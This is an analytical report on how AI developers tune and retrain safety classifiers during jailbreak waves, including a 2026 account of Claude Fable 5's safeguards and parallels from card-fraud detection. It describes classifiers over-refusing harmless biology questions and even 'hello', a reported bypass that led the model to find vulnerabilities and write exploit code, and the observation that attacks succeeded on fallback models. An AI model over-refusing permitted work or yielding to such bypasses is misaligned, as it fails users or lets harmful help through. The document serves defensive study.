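How much a lower threshold helps depends on how far below the current one the new attacks score. For MTK on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that recall on one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the missed attacks had all scored just below the threshold. By contrast, Karne found that four text classifiers, even when allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts, missed more than a third of the indirectly worded requests that the model answers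 but would refuse if they were worded bluntly. Before lowering a live threshold, the developer should therefore score a few confirmed attacks to see whether the lower threshold would catch them.

Separate thresholds for new and established accounts can provide most of the benefit of a looser threshold with a fraction of the added false positives. Suppose attacks make up 1% of traffic, and new accounts send 5% of all requests but 80% of the attacks. The developer can use the strict setting from the earlier comparison (95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate) or the looser one (97% and 0.3%).

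| Where the looser setting applies | Additional attacks caught per million requests | Additional false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 2,475 |
| New accounts only | 160 | 105 |

Loosening the setting only for new accounts gives 80% of the gain with about 4% of the false alarms. The advantage disappears if attackers move to older or stolen accounts, so the developer has to keep estimating each group's base rate. It is also hard to calibrate the setting for small groups. A product with 10,000 requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.1% produces only ten false alarms a day to learn from.

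Verified access is a special case of separate thresholds in which the developer knows more about users than the age of their accounts. If penetration testers and biologists have their own access, the developer can tighten the general threshold without blocking as much of their work. Checking credentials takes too long to start during a wave, so the developer has to set up the program beforehand. A verified account is also more valuable to steal, and the looser its safeguards, the more closely the developer needs to monitor it.

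### Experiments on rapid response

Narrow rules and retraining both start from examples of the new attack, and researchers have measured how few are enough. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed building defenses from such examples because attackers had publicly broken even strong fixed defenses within hours of release. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, each guarded by a classifier that screened the prompts. After seeing a few successful attacks of each kind, a defense had to stop both new attacks that used the same strategy and altered versions it had not seen.

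Peng and colleagues used a method they called jailbreak proliferation. For each observed attack, a language model made as many as 1,000 attempts to imitate the attack's style with different harmful requests. They then compared five ways of using this material, including automatically written text patterns and further training of the classifier.

With one example per strategy, further training of the classifier cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Text patterns also cut it more than 15-fold for the same strategies but did much worse on the altered versions, as narrow rules usually do. The retrained classifier needed the generated variants, since attacks succeeded against it about 12% of the time without them and 1.3% of the time with the full set.

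Further training only slightly increased the classifier's refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. Peng and colleagues reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, as any developer needs to do after retraining because the old threshold may not fit the new scores. They also trained it on harmless WildChat prompts, so refusals of harmless prompts may rise more for other users.

The experiment assumed somebody had already found the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate that step. Its small classifier measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. The classifier needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 0.85.

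Unusual wording is an unreliable trigger, however, because some harmful requests look ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found that AdaptiveGuard never updated on two new kinds of misinformation. Its F1 on one of them was 0.19, compared with 0.99 for their own system.

Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence from live use. Their system updates a small safety classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. The security team finds new threats through customers, its own tests and public research, and the system also reports clusters of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the training data. One round then has four steps:

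1. People confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in about five hours.
3. The system checks the labels and keeps mainly the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, in about three hours.
4. It retrains the classifier in about six hours and tests it.

This adds up to 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a corrective round of training. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. People had to take over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data.

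The illustrative jailbreak brings 10,000 attacks a day, of which the cascade misses 6,000. At that rate, about 4,000 attacks would get through during a 16-hour update, compared with 10,000 to 22,500 during a manual one. Temporarily lowering a threshold or adding a narrow rule could stop some of them before the update is finished.

One of Sangfor's cases also shows that the right response to a new technique may be to block less. Before its update, the classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts in that test, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Training on harmless role-play cut the false positive rate to 1.7% without reducing recall. A rate of 1.7% would still be far too high for ordinary traffic to a weapons cascade, so a developer has to test an updated classifier on everyday requests as well as difficult ones.

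Training a detector on one attack technique can weaken it against others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples, 800 of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones in the style of a single attack family, then reset the threshold to the same 5% allowance.

| Guarded model | Recall on the targeted family, before and after | Average recall on the other eleven, before and after |
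|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |

On Mistral, the change made every result worse, including recall on the family it was meant to catch. Sangfor guards against such losses by training its system on all earlier threats in every round. Over six updates, the system's scores on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3 points. Broader training data also helped in Karne's work, where training a classifier on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings raised its recall from 24% to 89% on the requests that the model answers.

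A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add written rules around it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns users' reports of mistakes into such rules, and lets a general rule influence decisions only after enough evidence has accumulated. It calculates a conservative estimate of each rule's accuracy from the number of reports for and against it. If, for illustration, the estimate is set so that the rule's true accuracy has a 90% chance of exceeding it, a rule with one supporting report and none against scores 32%, while one with 20 supporting reports and none against scores 90%. Developers can require a higher score for rules that allow requests than for rules that refuse them. The method still worked well when 20% of the reports had the wrong label, but Kim and colleagues tested it on privacy decisions and AI agents, not on a jailbreak wave.

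### How repeated adjustment can oscillate

Each adjustment relies on somewhat old measurements. Suppose a threshold is 4 log-odds units too high, and reviewers need a day to measure the error. Each day, the developer corrects the threshold by either all or a quarter of the previous day's error. The table compares the two approaches.

| Day | Error with full corrections | Error with quarter corrections |
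|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 |

With full corrections, the threshold is right on day 2, but the developer is still responding to day 1 and lowers it again. The threshold then swings between too high and too low indefinitely. With quarter corrections, it settles without overshooting but stays much too high for several days. Faster reviews are better than smaller corrections if the developer can get them, because they reduce the swings without slowing the response.

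Attackers can cause a similar cycle. When a lower threshold makes their technique fail, they leave, the estimated base rate falls, the developer raises the threshold, and they come back. The developer can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence to relax a threshold than to tighten it, and by keeping a tightened threshold in place for a minimum period.

Shadow testing, which Anthropic used for its production cascade, can reveal a bad change before it affects anyone if people review a sample of the recorded decisions. On a service with a million requests a day, a setting with a 0.05% false positive rate produces about 21 false alarms an hour. A doubling of that rate is noticeable within an hour, but a 15% increase takes about a day to detect.

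Gradual release limits the damage from anything the test missed, but it has to cover every part of an emergency change. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was gradually releasing a firewall change to protect customers from a serious software flaw. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that sends changes everywhere at once. Turning it off caused a 25-minute outage affecting about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to TechInformed.

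**Expiry dates** end emergency measures that people forget to remove. If each emergency rule wrongly blocks another 0.005% of harmless requests, 20 forgotten rules would triple the illustrative false positive rate, from 0.05% to 0.15%. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how old defenses against abuse had begun blocking legitimate users. GitHub compared what each rule blocked with what it was meant to block, and removed the rules that no longer served a purpose. It now plans to treat emergency measures as temporary by default (InfoQ, 2026).

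**Rollback** requires a previous version that still works. Sangfor retrains from the same base model each time, so it can discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in later ones. It releases an update only if F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and F1 on every earlier threat is no more than 0.05 below the previous version's. In principle, small losses could still add up, with six rounds of 0.04 lowering F1 by 0.24. Also testing each update against a fixed older version would catch this. The developer should also be able to reverse thresholds, rules and classifiers separately, because undoing them all during a wave could reopen a gap that one of the changes had closed.

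### Automatic recalibration or a fixed conservative threshold

A developer could avoid most of these problems by fixing the threshold for the worst expected base rate, as Cárdenas and colleagues recommend. Attackers can't manipulate a threshold that never responds to traffic, and a delay in measuring a wave does no additional damage. Published error rates also stay valid for longer. However, this threshold causes more false alarms on days without a wave.

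In a hypothetical year, a service receives a million requests a day and has two five-day waves in which attacks rise from 0.01% to 1% of traffic. One developer always uses the looser setting. Another uses the strict setting and switches to the looser one a day after each wave begins.

| Policy | Attacks missed in the year | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looser setting all year | 4,065 | 1,094,700 |
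| Switching, one day late | 5,175 | 202,250 |

The fixed policy stops 1,110 more attacks but raises about 892,000 more false alarms, or roughly 800 for each additional attack stopped. It is better if a missed attack does more harm than 800 false alarms, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but hard to defend for spam. Peng and colleagues similarly consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little damage, and potentially inadequate on its own when a single answer could cause great harm.

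Neither policy in the table helps much against a technique that scores far below both thresholds. A developer with a conservative fixed threshold still has to update the classifiers, so the dispute is partly about who or what approves each change. The case for automating approval is speed, since an attack can spread while a change waits. The main argument against it is that attackers supply some of the evidence used to decide on changes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the safety of the data used to update such classifiers as unresolved. Ming and colleagues automated nearly everything else but deliberately kept human confirmation at the start of each round, partly to make the system hard to poison. This confirmation takes about two of the 16 hours, so removing it would save little time.

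A reasonable compromise is to let the system tighten thresholds automatically, but only to settings the developer has already tested, and to require a person's approval to relax them. An attacker could still trigger the tighter setting to inconvenience other users, but the developer would know in advance roughly how many more false alarms it causes.

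## How Claude Fable 5's classifiers were retuned in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with very cautious classifier settings, tightened them at the end of June after a reported bypass, and loosened them in August and September.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four topics that trigger Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced language models. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) is supposed to answer instead.

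### A launch with a wide safety margin

Anthropic made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin covers much low-risk security work and some requests that Anthropic considers benign, such as debugging.

A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a request for a working exploit normally scores 4 in log-odds, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 3 (illustrative figures). The exploit request then scores 1, which is still above a threshold of −2, so it stays blocked. The jailbreak unblocks only requests that would normally score between −2 and 1, and most of those are probably harmless.

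At first, Anthropic barely tried to separate harmless biology and chemistry requests from harmful ones. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because newer models could help well-funded attackers with real laboratory research. It therefore sent most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8. It later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

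Tests before the launch suggested the safeguards were hard to defeat. An external bounty program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

### Early false alarms

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives a rough picture of how false positives affect users. In this small outside test, Opus 4.8 answered all 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them.

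| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The test's write-up calls such blocks a misfire, but they fit Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why high-school biology did worse than virology. The blocked requests also returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, and that error can stop a larger automated task.

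Some false alarms had no obvious connection to the request. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling. The classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of almost every session, including once when he had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files. The report doesn't identify the cause.

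Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's earlier weapons cascade, which counted individual queries and covered a much narrower subject. Counting sessions instead of queries can by itself account for a large difference. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger in about 0.5% of sessions with ten requests and about 5% of sessions with 100.

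An average also hides how unevenly fallbacks are spread. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and all of those fell back, along with 2% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be just under 4%. Independent evaluators saw this unevenness. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The MMLU test had produced no blocks in computer security, perhaps because its questions were about textbook knowledge.

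One safeguard, which limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, was initially hidden from users. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected to the secrecy. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and by June 11 it had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers against new threats. Making safeguards visible helps with that refinement because users can only report false positives they know about.

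### The Amazon report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

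Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all launches by leading developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic also said the government's letter had not given specific details of the security concern.

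Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the evidence for treating the bypass as minor. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On the company's severity scale, a jailbreak that adds no capability beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating.

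This is a good argument that the material in the Amazon report was not dangerous by itself, but it is weaker evidence about what someone could have extracted by developing the technique further. On that question, Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but that testing had evidently not led it to block the Amazon technique before launch. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in getting its model back on the market.

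### A new classifier in less than three weeks

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, and trained a new classifier to target the behavior it described. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model might provide information too vague to help an attacker. It also said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

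The order lasted 18 days, longer than the 16 to 24 hours Sangfor needs for an update. Those 18 days included the investigation and the discussions with the government, so they don't measure how quickly Anthropic can retrain a classifier.

The 99% figure is recall on one known technique, and defenses built for a particular attack often do worse when attackers reword it. Anthropic published no separate figure for reworded versions. It acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

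Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people try the technique. Suppose the new classifier stops about 99% of attempts but wrongly flags an additional 0.5% of a million coding requests a day, or 5,000. If there are 100 attempts a day, it causes about 50 additional false alarms for each attempt it stops. If there are 10,000, it causes about one for every two attempts it stops.

In its announcements about Fable 5, Anthropic doesn't give the share of attacks in the model's traffic or the load on its classifiers, either before or after the Amazon report. It also doesn't report that the technique spread. The episode is therefore evidence of how retuning burdens ordinary users, but not of how a cascade performs during a measured surge.

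paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought the model had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside benchmarking company took a day to find that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo writes that this happened quietly, but Anthropic had announced the increase in false alarms and said it would notify users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8.

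To prepare for the next bypass, Anthropic also opened a reporting program for outside researchers, began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and promised to start temporary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

Since the launch, Anthropic had also required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The policy lets the company investigate attacks spread across many requests and collect real examples of false alarms, but the company admits that it has hurt relations with customers. For Fable 5.1, which succeeded the model in September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

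### Narrower rules for biology

The next change went the other way. In early August, Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier with a more precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it did so over several weeks:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, such as interpreting laboratory results or studying biology.
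2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.
3. It created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic defended the remaining fallbacks by citing tests in which the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere.

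Anthropic retuned the classifiers after two months of complaints. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. After the update, one observer joked that the model still refused to answer basic questions about human reproduction.

The published 85% drop in fallbacks includes both false positives and justified fallbacks, so it doesn't show how much either one changed. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 50 were harmful or dual-use, and the new one flags 150. If the new one still catches all 50, false positives have fallen from 950 to 100, or by 89%. If it catches only 30, false positives have fallen to 120, or by 87%, and recall has fallen too, but the drop in fallbacks is still 85%.

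Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the same 85% as a reduction in how often the classifiers fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That would be a change in the false positive rate for one group of requests, whereas the August figure covers all biology-related fallbacks.

Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram of the update also shows a smaller safety margin. Working out how much each contributed would require measuring recall on the same set of attacks before and after the update.

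### Cybersecurity after Fable 5.1

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic continued to redirect penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

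Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do in June. Apart from the exploit demonstration, much of what they reported might have been permitted under the September rules. A developer that blocks many harmless tasks will receive more reports of "jailbreaks" that unlock only those tasks, and has to explain to a government why these jailbreaks matter less than others.

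Fable 5.1 was more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessor, and Anthropic kept the safety margin wide while it worked to make the classifiers more accurate. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much Fable 5.1's safeguards still reduce its performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says that handing some tasks to weaker models probably lowered Fable 5.1's results. paddo attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the difference may also be random variation between runs.

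The same commentator points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A fallback may therefore move the conversation to a model that is easier to manipulate.

### Access for verified professionals

Anthropic now runs two programs for people whose legitimate work the classifiers interrupt:

- **The Cyber Verification Program** is for defensive security work. In September it covered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models.
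- **The Life Sciences Verification Program**, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, stay in place.

The access programs took time to build. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a biology access program within weeks. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, the life sciences program had its first participants but was not yet open to scientists in general, and only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

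By November, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For everyone else, most applications automatically sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Customers who built their own software on Anthropic's API had to set up this fallback themselves.

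## What fraud detection has learned from attack surges

Payment companies dealt with sudden waves of attacks long before AI companies did, and they publish more figures about these attacks. They also screen in stages, with quick checks on every payment and slower ones on the few that look suspicious.

### How a card payment passes through the checks

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modeled on one in daily use at a payment company. It has five layers:

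1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance, the status of the card and the number of attempts. For online payments this takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent. Investigators write these rules, which have to be quick and cause very few false alarms.
3. Scoring rules compare the payment with the cardholder's history. A purchase on a different continent from one made less than an hour earlier would get a high score.
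4. A statistical model estimates the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and block the card if they confirm a fraud.

Only the first two layers act before the payment goes through, so the model can't stop the first fraudulent payment. The company can still block the card before the next payment, much like delayed review in a safety cascade. Other systems act sooner. Visa (2025) says its fraud models and other controls block suspicious payments within milliseconds.

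Many payment systems also use step-up authentication, which asks the customer for further proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone, when a payment looks risky. Like the second stage of a safety cascade, it uses more resources than the first check and affects fewer people. But the second stage of a cascade mostly examines the same text as the first, while step-up authentication collects new information. This information is useful because a thief with a stolen card number usually doesn't have the customer's phone.

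European law requires strong authentication for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported that this authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was meant to stop. Payment fraud still rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Fraudsters increasingly manipulate customers into making the payment themselves, and these customers can pass the identity check. The two institutions call the fraud rate stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, but rounding to one digit could hide a 20% increase.

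### One card-testing attack

In card testing, criminals try many stolen card numbers to find out which still work. *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide by the online payment processor Stripe, explains that criminals use scripts to make small payments or to save cards to an account without buying anything, both of which cardholders are less likely to notice. They then spend money with the working cards or sell them.

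Suppose an online shop normally receives 1,000 payment attempts a day, two of them fraudulent. Then a criminal tries 20,000 stolen card numbers there in one day. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Quantity | Ordinary day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Payment attempts | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Base rate | 0.2% | 95% |
| Attempts that banks decline | 5% | 76% |
| Attempts for less than $2 | 1% | 95% |

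The attack also changes the distribution of fraud scores. Nearly all scores are low on an ordinary day. The attack adds a second peak, whose position depends on what information the model uses. A $1 payment from a new customer is not very suspicious by itself, so a model that scores each payment separately may put the peak in the middle of the range. A model that also counts recent attempts from the same device can put the peak at the top.

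If the shop simply recalculated its threshold for a base rate of 95%, it would challenge or refuse nearly every customer. Velocity limits are more selective. They cap the number of attempts from one source, such as a card, an account, a device or an internet address, within a set period. This separates much of the attacker's traffic from everyone else's, so the shop can keep its usual threshold for the rest. The limits also work without any labeled examples of the attack. Their weakness follows from a simple bound:

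attempts that get through ≤ number of sources × limit per source

If each IP address is limited to ten attempts a day, a criminal who makes 20,000 attempts in a day can get at most 500 through with 50 addresses, but all of them with 2,000.

Stripe warns that filtering on one signal, such as the IP address, is usually not enough. It suggests combining limits with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from scripts. The first payment from an address goes through without a test, but further attempts from that address over the next several hours require one. A customer who buys once therefore doesn't see the test unless someone else at the same address has recently bought something.

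Banks may decline more of a shop's genuine payments even after a card-testing attack ends, because a high rate of declined payments makes all of the shop's transactions look riskier. Shops can make this worse by repeatedly retrying failed payments, because a burst of retries with a low success rate resembles card testing.

### Stripe's surge of 2022

Stripe has published a case study of a wave that lasted from February to August 2022. At its peak, the company blocked more than 20 million card-testing attempts a day. By Stripe's own account, it responded in three ways:

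- It sped up the flow of data to its fraud system, so that it could launch an improved model within an hour instead of a day or two.
- It built a model specifically for card testing. This required new ways of labeling transactions, because card networks don't provide labels for card testing.
- It added dozens of limits on the number of requests its systems would process in a short period.

The new limits blocked nearly 40 million attempts that year, only about two days' worth at the peak rate. Stripe says it blocked an additional 400 million fraudulent transactions in total and halved the number of card-testing attacks that got through, without wrongly blocking a larger share of legitimate payments. So most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the limits, although the case study doesn't break down the results by measure.

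### Company figures for 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions and said it had increased the company's detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, the rate rose from 59% to 97%, which is a relative increase of 64%. The share of attacks that Stripe missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%, almost a fourteenfold reduction.

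These are the company's own figures, and neither account gives the corresponding false positive rate. The 97% also depends on Stripe's own labels, so it excludes attacks that both the model and the labeling method missed.

The model assesses each payment alongside the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant. The distillation campaigns against Claude gave AI developers a similar reason to look beyond single requests.

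Visa calls card testing "enumeration". The table combines Visa's own figures from a press release about holiday shopping (Visa, 2025), its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), and a November press release (Visa, 2026).

| Period | Enumeration attempts | Fraud that Visa blocked | Losses from enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Friday weekend, 2025 | Not given | 144% more suspected fraud of all kinds than a year earlier | Not given |
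| July to December 2025 | Not given | 13% more separate enumeration attacks | 16% lower than a year earlier |
| January to June 2026 | 35% more than a year earlier | 200% more enumeration transactions than in the previous six months | 21.4% lower than a year earlier |

None of these figures gives the base rate, and the holiday figure is especially hard to interpret because it counts suspected fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that genuine customers also buy more, and buy differently, during holidays.

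The loss figures are more informative. If attempts rose by 35% and losses fell by 21.4%, the average loss per attempt fell by about 42%. That suggests better defenses, although attackers may also have been trying lists with fewer working cards.

Visa warns that its success against card testing doesn't mean total risk is shrinking, because criminals move to weaker targets. It identified nearly $1 billion in scam activity in the second half of 2025. The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), a Ghanaian newspaper's account of Visa's latest report, puts the figure for the following six months at more than $1.4 billion. Incidents involving outside payment providers rose by 62%. Visa recommends tracking where attempts and losses are moving as well as whether they are falling. An AI developer would have to do the same across its products, since a tighter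 cascade on one model may send attackers to another.

### Few reviewers and late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how to train a fraud model when investigators can check only a few cases. They used about 76.6 million online card payments from two periods between 2013 and 2015, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, while the larger of the two datasets had about 185,000 payments a day, roughly 440 of them fraudulent.

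The labels come from two sources. Investigators check some cards and label their payments the same day. Cardholders report other frauds later, and the company eventually treats every undisputed payment as genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed in their main tests that these later labels took a week to arrive.

Measurements from a real system support that assumption. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that only 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so later behavior often provides evidence before a label is available. A safety team could similarly reassess an earlier exchange when the same account sends more requests.

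The investigators' labels arrive quickly but are biased. They cover payments from the cards that the current model ranks as most suspicious, so they include few ordinary payments and few of the frauds that the model misses. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then averaged the two models' probabilities. The table gives their results for the larger dataset.

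| Training data | Precision of the alerts | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds of label in one model | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Immediate correct labels for all payments (impossible in practice) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

Keeping the investigators' labels separate from the late labels helps investigators find about 37 fraudulent cards a day instead of 25. When one model learns from both, the late labels outweigh the investigators' labels because there are so many more of them.

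The model with immediate labels for every payment ranked payments best overall, but its alerts were less precise than those of the averaged models. The model trained only on investigators' labels produced precise alerts but ranked payments worst overall. A similar model might work well as the second stage of a safety cascade, which handles suspicious requests, but would be a poor first stage, because the first stage must screen all traffic.

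A standard correction for biased samples lowered precision from 73% to 68% in the larger dataset and from 73% to 59% in the smaller one. The correction gives more weight to labeled payments that were unlikely to be selected for checking, but these were also the least likely to be fraudulent. The corrected version also used a different type of model, which may explain part of the drop.

The researchers also tested sudden changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with the late labels alone, so recent labels reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

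As the base-rate formula would predict, the alerts were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. But with only 100 checks a day, investigators could find at most a third of the cards on a day with 300 fraudulent ones. More reviewers helped somewhat. In the 2013 data, the number of fraudulent cards found was 40% of the maximum possible with 100 checks a day, and 48% of the maximum possible with 300.

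### Unemployment benefits during the pandemic

Attack waves can also coincide with a surge of genuine demand. When the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States in 2020, new claims for unemployment benefits rose from about 200,000 a week to about 6 million. At first, a new program for the self-employed and others let applicants certify their own eligibility.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud had cost the unemployment programs between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid in that period. The estimate measures money, so it doesn't give the share of claims that were fraudulent.

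The total number of claims was a poor warning sign of fraud because most of the increase came from genuine claims. Self-certification got money to people quickly but removed a check just as the program became an attractive target, which is close to failing open. An AI company that launches a popular product could likewise have a second stage at capacity, many new users and pressure not to turn them away.

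### Which lessons carry over

Reserving review capacity for unusual cases carries over well from fraud detection to AI safety. During a card-testing wave, thousands of nearly identical cases can fill the review queue and keep reviewers from reaching a rarer but more expensive fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count cards instead of payments, so a card with ten suspicious payments takes up only one place in the queue. That doesn't help when a criminal uses each card once, but grouping cases by device or internet address might. An AI developer could review a few examples from each cluster of similar prompts and reserve the remaining places for flagged prompts outside the clusters.

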